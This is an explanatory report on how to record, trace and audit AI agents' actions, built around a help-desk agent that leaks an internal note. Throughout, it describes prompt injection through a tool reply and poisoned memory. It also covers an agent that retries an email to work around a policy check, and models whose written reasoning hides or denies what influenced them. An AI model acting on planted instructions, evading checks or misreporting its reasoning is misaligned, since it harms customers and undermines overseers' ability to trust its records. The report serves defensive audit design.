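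OpenTelemetry's own eBPF software reached version 1.0.0 on 30 October 2026. It can produce traces from Linux programs without changes to their source code, and it supports some generative AI calls. OpenTelemetry recommends adding instrumentation inside the program for events whose meaning is not visible from outside. The help-desk company would need this to record a ticket number or an employee's approval, because the kernel handles an approval the same way as any other data.

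### Graphs that connect the records

Even with better records, an investigator still has to work out how they fit together. Several researchers propose storing an agent's run as a provenance graph, in which each node is a piece of information or a step, and each link has a type. For the late-order email, the nodes would include Ruiz's request, the customer files, the tracking reply, each tool call and the draft. An investigator could start from the disclosed sentence, follow a link back to the file it came from, and then to the call that opened the file.

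*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on this subject and distinguishes links that show something influenced a step from links that show a piece of evidence supports a claim. People often confuse the two. The tracking reply supports the sentence "your parcel will arrive on Friday" if it gives Friday as the delivery date. If it also contains an instruction that leads the agent to open another customer's file, it influences that step without justifying it. A false note in the agent's memory can likewise cause an action without supporting any claim.

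A reviewer checking whether the email was accurate needs the links that show support. An investigator looking for an attack needs the links that show influence, because a graph of support alone would leave out the planted instruction. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the full graph of the run and derive the view of supporting evidence from it. The full graph could not be derived from that view, since two different runs can rest on the same evidence.

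Influence is much harder to record than order. A framework can record that the tracking reply was in the prompt when the model requested the second file, but not that the reply caused the request, because the model processes the whole prompt together and does not mark which sentence led to which call. Software or a person has to infer that link. The survey proposes labelling each link with how it was produced, which would let an investigator tell recorded facts from guesses.

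In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose Agent-BOM, which combines such a graph with a bill of materials. One layer lists the parts that exist before a run, such as models, prompts, tools and stored memory. The other records what happens during the run, including the agent's goal, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for instance, which version of a tool carried out an action. Each node or link can also carry security information, such as where a text came from and whether a person confirmed an action.

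The researchers then express an audit rule as a query with four parts. For the help-desk email, the query might work as follows:

1. It finds the starting point, which is a sent email that contains text from an internal note.
2. It goes backward to find where the note came from and what led the agent to read it.
3. It goes forward to find where else the text went, such as the agent's memory or another agent.
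4. It checks the conditions for a violation, such as whether the text was confidential and whether Ruiz had approved its use.

The forward step is particularly useful because the sub-agent may have saved a summary of the note. If it did, the same disclosure could happen again next week, and a log search for the original email would not reveal that risk.

Li and colleagues built a plugin that constructs the graph from live runs of the open-source agent OpenClaw. They tested it in four attack scenarios covering ten kinds of risk from OWASP's list. The scenarios involved memory poisoned in an earlier session, a hijacked component that led to unexpected code execution, several hijacked agents, and abuse of privileges and trust. They report that the graph accurately reconstructed the attack chains.

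The four chosen scenarios are good evidence that the graph can represent complicated attacks, but weak evidence about everyday use, where an investigator also needs to know how often a query matches a harmless run. Li and colleagues also compared Agent-BOM with nine existing kinds of record, including ordinary logs, traces and software bills of materials. They checked whether six questions, such as where a risk entered and whether it spread to other agents, could be answered directly from each. No more than two could be fully answered from any of the nine, while all six could be answered from Agent-BOM. The researchers chose these questions as requirements for their own design, so the comparison mainly shows what they wanted Agent-BOM to do.

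Part of the graph also relies on uncertain data. A chain from "goal" to "decision" to "action" might look like proof of a motive, but it records only an explanation the model generated.

No common test yet shows which graph design works best. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the whole chain of provenance, and few systems that protect their traces against later changes. Their survey is also limited, because they assembled it by following citations from 15 starting works and no independent second person checked their classifications. Seventeen of the 71 works were preprints, which were most common in areas such as live enforcement and monitoring, where they found the largest gaps.

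### Delay, storage and engineering work

The published delays are short, but they measure different things:

| System | What the test timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The complete check, including a request to a gateway on a local system | Median 8.3 ms, 99th percentile 23.1 ms |
| ElephantBroker | Retrieving a stored decision | Under 5 ms |
| Microsoft's MCP gateway | Applying the policy rules only | Under 1 ms |
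| AgentSight | A complete programming task | 0.4% to 4.9% longer |

The Aegis figures are the most useful for a company considering a gateway, because they cover the whole check. Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive calls, and the check added no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. They put a typical model response at one to 30 seconds. Ten calls with a delay of 23.1 milliseconds each would add less than a quarter of a second to a request. A gateway in a distant data centre would take longer, and so would one handling many agents at once.

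*Governed MCP* (2026) puts tool calls through six layers of checks in the operating system's kernel. One layer searches for suspicious patterns in an average of 7.5 microseconds, and writing the audit record takes 0.73 microseconds. But in a related test, the pattern search alone caught only about 13 of 50 hostile prompts. The rest would go to a slower layer that uses a model to judge the call, so the full system takes longer than these figures suggest.

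Human review causes by far the longest delay. Aegis pauses the agent while a person considers a risky call, and checks for an answer every two seconds for up to five minutes. A customer who has waited a day for an email will hardly notice the delay, but one in a live chat may leave.

Storage costs depend mainly on how much of the text a company keeps. At about six bytes a word, the earlier estimate of 27.5 million words a day for complete prompts comes to around 165 megabytes a day, or 60 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Disk space is unlikely to be the main obstacle for one help-desk agent, though it would be a significant expense for a company with thousands of agents. OpenTelemetry also warns that a single prompt can be larger than a monitoring product accepts in one field, and that the company may have to control access to the text separately from access to the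 rest of its telemetry.

Engineering work is harder to price. Yuan and colleagues install Aegis with two lines of code, without changing the agent's existing code. The company still has to write policies, decide which calls need review and find reviewers. Instrumenting a framework takes more work at the start. OpenTelemetry describes finding where to attach the instrumentation, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result, and maintaining it as the framework changes. A company that uses several frameworks may have to repeat this work for each one.

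The eBPF systems avoid most of that work because the kernel's interfaces change more slowly than agent frameworks do. But the company has to run privileged software on every machine that hosts an agent, and it needs engineers who can maintain that software. For the help-desk company, which has one agent and a few tools, framework traces with arguments switched on would probably be the cheapest way to get the missing ticket number. A gateway makes more sense if the company has to stop certain calls or runs agents on many frameworks.

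### If the gateway fails

A gateway that checks every tool call will be out of service for almost nine hours a year if it is available 99.9% of the time. During those hours, the company can let calls through unchecked, which gives attackers a reason to bring the gateway down, or block them all, which can halt the help desk, refunds and anything else that agents handle.

As a precaution, Aegis marks a call as suspicious if its arguments contain too much nested text to inspect fully. The tests Yuan and colleagues describe cover attacks, delay and false alarms, but not an outage.

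A working gateway can also apply one badly written rule to every agent in the company, blocking legitimate emails or letting a dangerous call through, whereas a fault in one framework would affect only the agents built on it. An attacker who took over the gateway could approve calls and read every call's arguments, including customers' details.

The company can run several copies of a gateway to survive a hardware failure, but copies with the same rules will make the same mistakes. Records kept outside the gateway offer some protection against these mistakes. If the mail server logs an email that has no matching entry at the gateway, either the agent bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost the record, and someone needs to investigate.

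## When is a record good enough for an audit?

The customer who complained about the email wants to know what happened. The help-desk company also needs to know whether anyone broke its rules, and Ruiz may want proof of who was responsible. Better instrumentation gives the company more records, but they may not be enough to answer these questions.

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and a company reaches it when someone can determine whether a system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. Observability, by contrast, helps operators see what a running system is doing, usually so that they can fix it. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent can be accountable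 without auditability. If nobody recorded Ruiz's approval, even an excellent auditor cannot establish from the log that Ruiz gave it.

One account divides an audit verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence was protected. Each part depends on a separate condition.

### Five conditions for one email

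An auditor first has to recover the actions that matter. These include tool calls, database queries, approvals and hand-overs between agents, but not every internal state of the model. Nian and colleagues use two measures:

Action coverage = relevant actions in the record / all relevant actions

Record fidelity = average share of the necessary fields that survive, for each recorded action

The fields an audit record needs depend on the action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists six that compliance guides specify: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data accessed and its classification, the operation, the result of the policy check, and a tamper-evident timestamp.

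Suppose the late-order ticket involved five relevant actions. The agent looked up the customer, queried the tracking service, handed the drafting to a sub-agent, obtained Ruiz's approval and sent the email. If the log records all of them except the approval, action coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. If the entries for the two lookups have all six fields, and the entries for the hand-over and the email have three each, record fidelity is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 0.75.

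Neither measure is much use alone. Deleting the two incomplete entries would raise fidelity to 1 but lower coverage to 0.4. A log that listed every tool's name and nothing else would have perfect coverage and very low fidelity. Both measures also count all actions equally, so a coverage of 0.8 could mean that the log is missing a harmless lookup or the email itself. Calculating coverage also requires a complete list of what the agent did, which a tester can prepare but the help-desk company does not have the morning after a complaint.

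The record also has to cover the whole run. In Nian and colleagues' version of the email case, a policy check blocks the agent's first email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. A log with only the database query and the final email would not show that the agent might have been working around the check.

Nian and colleagues measure a record's completeness by the share of phases it shows and the amount of activity missing from it. A log that shows nine of ten phases may lack one step or a thousand. An unrecorded retry also looks the same as one that never happened, and this problem remains unsolved. They suggest that frameworks may need to mark the start and end of each phase.

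Establishing responsibility for an action requires a chain from whatever carried it out back to the person who started it. For the sub-agent's database query, the chain might run from the MCP server through the sub-agent and the help-desk agent to Ruiz. If the log identifies only the server and the sub-agent, two of the four links are missing and the action does not count as fully attributed. Delegation tokens can supply the missing names, but they show who had authority to act, not what caused the action.

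The remaining two conditions are that someone can check the company's policies against the record, and that the evidence is intact. All the other conditions depend on this last one, because a person who can edit the log unnoticed can add an approval or remove a retry.

A company would set a minimum for each condition and call a run auditable if it meets every minimum. Nian and colleagues do not say how high those minimums should be. They argue only informally that five conditions are enough, and they accept that future agents, such as ones that control physical machines, may need more.

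### One missing field

Some policies, such as "an employee must approve every email", are simple enough for software to check. Nian and colleagues call these structural policies. A check can find that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record has too little information to tell.

If the log has no field for approvals, the approval policy is undecidable, and recording more events of the same kind does not help. A log of a million emails could include every recipient, time and word of text without showing whether anyone approved any of them. If four of the company's ten policies depend on approvals, the company can decide at most six from that log, so its decidability rate cannot exceed 0.6.

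Nian and colleagues prove this in a few lines from their definition of a required field, and they call it "not a deep result". It is still useful in practice, because it means a company should write its policies before it chooses what to log. For example, to enforce "no email may contain text marked as internal", the help-desk company would have to mark the note in the customer's file and keep that mark attached when the agent copied or paraphrased the text, which ordinary logs of tool calls do not do.

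Other policies require judgement, such as Nian and colleagues' example that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. A postcode may be harmless in one email and identify someone in another, depending on what else the recipient knows. Nian and colleagues leave open which of these policies software could check, and everything they formalise or test concerns structural policies.

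### Would ordinary observability be enough?

Detailed traces may not be enough for an audit. Nian and colleagues argue that observability tools leave two conditions, responsibility and intact evidence, entirely unaddressed. Their evidence is a 2024 survey of 17 tools, which is old for such a fast-changing market. Microsoft's Agent 365, for instance, now gives each agent it manages its own identity.

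The reply holds for the default settings of many tools, but it does not show that observability and auditability need separate systems. The help-desk company could use the same OpenTelemetry traces for both if it added approvals, employees' names and signatures to them and kept every trace instead of a sample.

Records are still necessary even if blocking harmful actions matters more than explaining them afterwards, because a gateway can allow something it should have stopped, or a person can override it. A gateway such as Aegis can block actions and also record each decision as it makes it. Records would still be needed with better-behaved models, because some failures come from a changed tool or outside service. If the delivery company's service returned another customer's details, a model that followed its instructions perfectly could still put them in an email.

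### How a hash chain shows a change

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels:

- Level 0, none: someone can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry includes a hash of the one before it.
- Level 3, signed: a digital signature also lets outsiders verify entries without relying on the original system.

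*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, explains how to build such a chain. The software computes each entry's hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The table shows a chain with invented hashes, shortened to four characters:

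| Number | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened customer 4417's file | 0000 | 9c1e |
| 2 | Agent opened customer 5203's file | 9c1e | 47ab |
| 3 | Agent emailed customer 4417 | 47ab | e05d |

Suppose somebody edits entry 2 to hide that the agent opened the wrong file. An auditor who recomputes its hash now gets, say, 81f2 instead of 47ab. If that person also changes the stored hash to 81f2, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still refers to 47ab, so the chain breaks there.

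The culprit can avoid this by recomputing every hash from entry 2 onward, which a computer can do quickly. According to *aiAuthZ*, an auditor can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the latest hash with a copy kept elsewhere, for example in storage that does not allow changes. A signature adds protection because forging one requires the private key. But if the help-desk company holds the key to its own log, it can sign an altered version, so the signature protects a customer much less against the company than against outsiders.

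The timing of the signature also matters. If a company signs its log after a complaint arrives, an auditor can tell whether anyone has changed the log since it was signed, but Nian and colleagues note that the signature cannot show whether anyone altered it earlier.

### Unaltered does not mean true or complete

A hash can help show that a record existed in a certain form. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring agents' records in a blockchain, acknowledges that this does not automatically prove who wrote the record, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the contents are true. If a faulty framework logs an approval that nobody gave, a hash chain will preserve the false entry unchanged.

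Missing entries are just as serious. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain still verifies after losing its newest entries, because the remaining links are intact. Without entry 3, the table above would still be a valid chain of two entries, with no record of the email. A copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the loss, but not an event that the software never logged.

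Such gaps are most likely when a system is under strain. The component that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls may depend on a database, a cache and a network, any of which can fail. *No Decision Without a Record* notes that several published designs write their audit records separately from the decision or let the agent continue when logging fails. An agent at a busy help desk could therefore send emails during a database fault and leave no record of them, while the rest of the log passes every check.

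*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's framework kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the framework exposed all 28. The sample is small, but the result is to be expected because the framework computes its hashes from whatever it writes down.

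The paper also shows that violations are easier to prove than compliance. One authentic entry can show that an agent did something it had no permission to do, if there is a complete list of its permissions. A clean log from the company under audit cannot show that the agent always complied, because the log would look the same if a violation had gone unrecorded. To prove compliance, an auditor needs independent records that would have captured any violation. The mail server can provide these for emails, but not for text sent in a query to the delivery company.

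Numbering the entries in a record can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders for five kinds of event: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to memory and delegation. Each recorder numbers its own entries, so if tool call 212 is followed by 214, the auditor knows that 213 is missing. This works only for activity that passes through a recorder. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar system that is meant only to protect the events that reach it, not to ensure that the record is complete.

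A single entry can also be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports figures from a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and hashed what it found. The company had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading at exactly its limit of about eight megabytes. The hashes were correct, but only for the part the software had read.

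Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a declaration of its scope: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why. If the help-desk system kept only the first 1,000 characters of each tracking reply, a signed entry could lack the planted instruction that caused the disclosure. The auditor would at least know from the declaration that the rest of the reply was missing.

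### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes the auditor has no log. An employee may have pasted an agent's text into a report, or several companies may each hold part of the record and refuse to share it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text could identify the agents that wrote it.

The method gives each agent a secret key. As the agent writes, the key slightly changes the probability of choosing each token (a word or part of a word). A reader does not notice the pattern, but an auditor with a register of the keys can test for it. The auditor's software moves a window of 64 tokens along the text, scores each window against every key, and marks a likely boundary between agents wherever the best-matching key changes.

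In groups of four to six agents, the new method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two adapted watermarking methods, which also hide signals in text, assigned 74.4% to 84.2% correctly. The new method beat the better of the two by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points in each of the nine test settings. A statistical method that used only a profile of each agent, with no hidden signal, reached 72.9% to 76.6%. Hidden signals therefore help, but by this measure the new method is only moderately better than older ones.

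*Auditable Agents* cites these results alongside a much lower one. After the researchers removed all agents' names, "agent-level attribution" was between 21.51% and 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the baselines. The original paper shows that this result is not comparable with the accuracy of over 80% in the token test, because it comes from a different dataset and a harder task, deciding which agent had caused a failure. The auditor had no names in the token test either, so removing them does not explain the difference.

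With all names intact, the new method identified the responsible agent in only 33% to 54% of cases, and it kept 45% to 65% of that accuracy after the names were removed. The baselines' scores near zero are weak evidence against them, because they used the same procedures for finding the culprit but had no hidden signal to restore the names, and a transcript that calls every agent "Agent" gave them no name to choose. A small 2024 model judged who was at fault, so a current model might do better.

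The method has limited use for the help-desk email. Every agent has to add its signal while it writes, which requires control over how the model chooses tokens. A company that rents a model may not have that control. A short email might also fill little more than one 64-token window. Translating text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than five percentage points. The tests did not include attackers who remove or forge the signal.

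Even a perfect result would show only that the drafting sub-agent wrote the sentence with the internal note, not where the sub-agent found the note or whether a policy allowed its use. Nian and colleagues therefore treat recovery as a supplement to good logs. Recovery cannot restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace in the text.

### A trail that includes decisions

Records of a single ticket also leave out decisions that people made months earlier, such as whether to let the agent send email. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that records these decisions alongside technical events.

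The design has three layers. The capture layer collects events from the software that trains, tests and runs a model. It also gives people a form for recording approvals, exceptions to the usual rules, and formal statements, along with who is responsible and why. The storage layer keeps everything in one append-only hash chain. The audit layer verifies the chain, filters it by model or date, and exports the relevant part.

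For the help-desk company, this trail could show which model version and prompt were live on the day of the email, who had approved them, and on what conditions. If Ruiz's manager had waived the approval step, the waiver would appear between the technical changes made before and after it. The company could also require that an approval be logged before any deployment starts, and software could check that this rule was followed.

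The trail would be less helpful for reconstructing the email. Nian and colleagues point out that the trail covers a model's life cycle, from training to monitoring, and has no events for sub-agents or retries. The sample software also stores hashes of requests and replies, with an optional short preview, instead of their full text. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor could only use the hashes to confirm that a copy of the email obtained elsewhere was genuine.

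In the basic version, a chain still passes the check after someone removes its last entries, so Ojewale and colleagues go too far when they say that the check confirms nobody has altered or truncated it. They also suggest anchoring the log with an outside timestamping service, which would help an auditor notice the missing entries.

The researchers' most useful idea for the delivery company is a signed pointer. The company could supply a reference to its own log entry and a hash of the contents without revealing the entry. In a dispute, an auditor could ask for the entry and check that it matched the hash. The researchers built a small Python library to show the design is practical, but they did not try it in an investigation. They also acknowledge that the trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

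### How independent is the auditor?

A good record can still lead to a bad audit if the auditor has a reason to overlook a fault or is likely to make the same mistake as the agent. Professional rules usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead give each audit three grades from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | How well the evidence resists changes |
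|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most a cloud host | Signed records whose hashes an outside party has witnessed |
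| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component and no data path | Records from protected hardware that can prove which code produced them |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit by a regulator would get 0 if the auditor used the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's own account of what it did.

Unlike Nian and colleagues' integrity levels, Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence grades depend on who could have altered a record. A log that the help-desk company signed with its own key would reach Nian and colleagues' top level, but probably only Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade 1, because no outsider had witnessed it. The same applies to the basic version of Ojewale and colleagues' trail.

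Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to an invented agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. An internal audit team checks the agent's work with a second agent, which uses the same family of models and reads the provider's logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0, the same as if the agent had reviewed its own work. If an instruction hidden in a supplier's note fooled the first agent, it would probably fool the second, and an operator could have rewritten the logs. An outside firm using a different supplier's model, fixed matching rules and hardware-protected records would get 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2.

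The concern about shared models has some experimental support. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent information as two. They use a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, no number of reviewers can be equivalent to more than two independent ones. However, the judges in that study scored text, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say the result may not apply to audits.

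The researchers' headline figure, that the internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, needs more caution because they calculated it from assumptions and did not measure it. They multiplied a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches a fault by a 60% chance that the team reports it. They chose the 60%, and the 9.9% follows from their assumption that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first. Other reasonable choices give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors might find themselves. The figure illustrates how much a shared model could weaken an audit.

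The overall grade, which is the lowest of the three, can be misleading. In the same model, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 catches at least 51.6% of each kind of fault, while an outside firm with 2, 2 and 2 has a higher overall grade but may catch only 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this weakness and require auditors to publish all three grades. They also require a named person to sign the audit opinion, even if AI systems did much of the checking.

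### Can a log show why the agent did it?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the Five Eyes agencies want companies to log this reasoning. Suppose the help-desk agent wrote that it included the internal note "to give the customer full context". An auditor might accept that as the explanation and never look at the tracking reply.

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent traces, rank an agent's stated reasons as the weakest kind of link, below links that software recorded or that someone inferred later. A log of those reasons proves what the model wrote, but it doesn't prove how the model reached its decision.

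Experiments support this caution. Researchers often plant a hint in a prompt and then check whether a model that used the hint mentions it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models' written reasoning revealed the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. It also cites a 2026 study in which models denied relying on hints even when asked directly. A planted instruction in a tracking reply is a similar outside influence, so the agent might well not mention it.

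The problem also appears without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model could answer "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X. In the paper's own experiments, some models' reasoning left out important parts of the decision.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. The reasoning behind a long calculation may therefore be more revealing than the reasoning behind a routine email, which the model could probably have written without reasoning. The paper also cites research in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

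An agent's claims about its actions are easier to check than its claims about the reasons for them. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) compares agents' reports of their actions with their tool-call logs, a kind of check that the Five Eyes agencies recommend. An auditor can also check whether the stated reasoning is consistent with the action, but *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* points out that a model can invent a consistent explanation after the fact.

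Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether something influenced an agent by replaying the run without it. The help-desk company could run the ticket several times with the suspicious sentence in the tracking reply and several times without it, because agents vary between runs and one attempt of each kind would prove little. If the note appeared in seven of ten runs with the sentence and in none of ten without it, the sentence would be a likely cause. The company can do this only if it kept the full prompt, the tool replies and the contents of the agent's memory, and if the supplier still offers the same version of the model.

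## What do laws and official standards require to be logged, and what limits it?

Most official documents on agents recommend, but do not require, keeping the records a company would need to replay a ticket, and data-protection law may stop the company from keeping some of them for long.

The main binding duties come from the EU's AI Act and cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The Australian Government's AI technical standard has an addendum on agents, which lists what government agencies "must" and "should" do but does not cover private companies. The Five Eyes guidance and the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) are both voluntary. The table leaves out NIST's overlays for agents, which have no public draft yet.

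| Document | Status | Date | Addressee | What to record | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Binding | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Events that help to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor the system | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding | Same dates | Companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems | The logs the system generates, if they control them | At least six months |
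| Australian addendum | Government standard | Undated | Australian government agencies | Who is accountable, how agents reach decisions, and prompts, inputs and outputs | The agency sets the period |
| Five Eyes guidance | Voluntary | 1 May 2026 | Organisations that use agents | Prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and actions | The organisation decides |
| Singapore Consensus, companion report | Voluntary | July 2026 | Developers and users of agents | Whatever makes the agent auditable | The organisation decides |

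### The EU's logging duties

No company has to comply with the AI Act's logging articles yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

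Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). It defines these events by how the records will be used. The log must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer, the organisation using it, monitor its operation.

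The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Such a system must log when each use started and ended, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out what is relevant to log. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session. The provider of an agent that sorts job applications would therefore have to decide whether to log each change to the agent's memory or each hand-over to a sub-agent.

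Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

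If a supplier hosts the whole agent, the deployer may have few logs "under their control", and most of the duty will fall on the supplier. Neither article requires an outside service, such as the delivery company in the help-desk example, to keep the logs of its own tools. But Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with companies that supply its tools or services, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A provider could use the agreement to secure access to a supplier's logs, although the article doesn't mention logs. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this duty. The 2026 amendments made breaches of it punishable by a fine.

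Deployers must also monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, report serious incidents, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They will find these duties difficult if the provider took a narrow view of which events are relevant.

Companies can usually show that they comply with an EU law by following a harmonised standard, which is an official technical specification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, and that the rest are still in development.

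### When is an agent high-risk?

The European Commission regards agents as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by EU safety law, is a safety component of such a product, or has a use listed in Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Working in one of these areas does not by itself make an agent high-risk, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

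Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on the purpose its provider intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret the classification rules. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that a system whose intended purpose matches none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk under Annex III. Human oversight doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, because the Act requires such oversight of every system in it. An agent that ranks job applicants would still be subject to the logging duties even if a manager approved each ranking.

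A company also cannot avoid them by dividing the work among several agents. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the draft guidelines treat connected agents as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The exception covers only components that are genuinely separable, do purely procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

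The help-desk agent is probably not high-risk, because answering questions about late parcels is not a listed use. The harm done by disclosing the internal note does not change this, since the test is based on purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* considers it a weakness of the Act that agents with a significant effect on people may fall outside its core duties.

The company could bring the agent under those duties just by editing the system prompt and adding a tool so that the agent also ranks job applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The company would then have to meet Article 12 itself, even though another firm wrote the software. The original supplier would have to hand over documentation and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not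 turn its product into a high-risk system. An inventory that triggers a review whenever an agent's prompt or tools change could catch this.

The Act also exempts agents already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Agents change often, so their exemption will often depend on whether a new model or a new set of tools counts as a significant change in design.

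The Act's transparency rules still apply to agents outside the high-risk category, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but these rules do not require a log of an agent's tool calls. The 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office order some companies to retain any data it needs to check their compliance. This power covers agents whose developer also built the underlying model, whether or not the agents are high-risk.

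### How much does Article 12 really demand?

Researchers interpret the logging duty differently. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reconstructing the chain of authority behind an action becomes a legal obligation for high-risk agents. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires, because the log may not show how the recorded events relate to the question a supervisor has to answer.

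Article 12 mentions neither authority nor delegation, which favours the cautious reading. A log that listed every tool call but no approvals might be lawful until a regulator or court decided that approvals are "relevant" events. A company that relied on this would take a risk, because it also has to show that people could oversee the system effectively.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures all of it. Article 12 applies to the system, so a provider with five connected agents may have a log for each that looks complete and still be unable to trace the system's decision. The paper proposes a protocol to link the agents' traces but leaves its formal specification to future work.

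### Australia's addendum and the Singapore Consensus

Australia's addendum covers agents directly, so it is more specific than the AI Act about what to record. Agencies must assign human accountability and explain how their agents reach decisions. They should also capture the information needed for their records, including prompts that agents create and the inputs and outputs throughout a workflow. An agency following this advice for a help-desk agent would keep the prompt that the parent agent wrote for its sub-agent.

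The word "must" applies only to the general duties of accountability and explanation. More detailed measures, such as records that an auditor can review, appear under "this may include". One of these measures is to record the model's step-by-step reasoning, which experiments have shown to be an unreliable guide to why a model acted. Where this reasoning could expose personal information, the addendum suggests keeping an auditable record of the decision instead. For the late-order email, this record might show that the agent used the customer's order history and the tracking reply. That would protect the customer's privacy, but it might leave out the planted instruction that an investigator needs to find.

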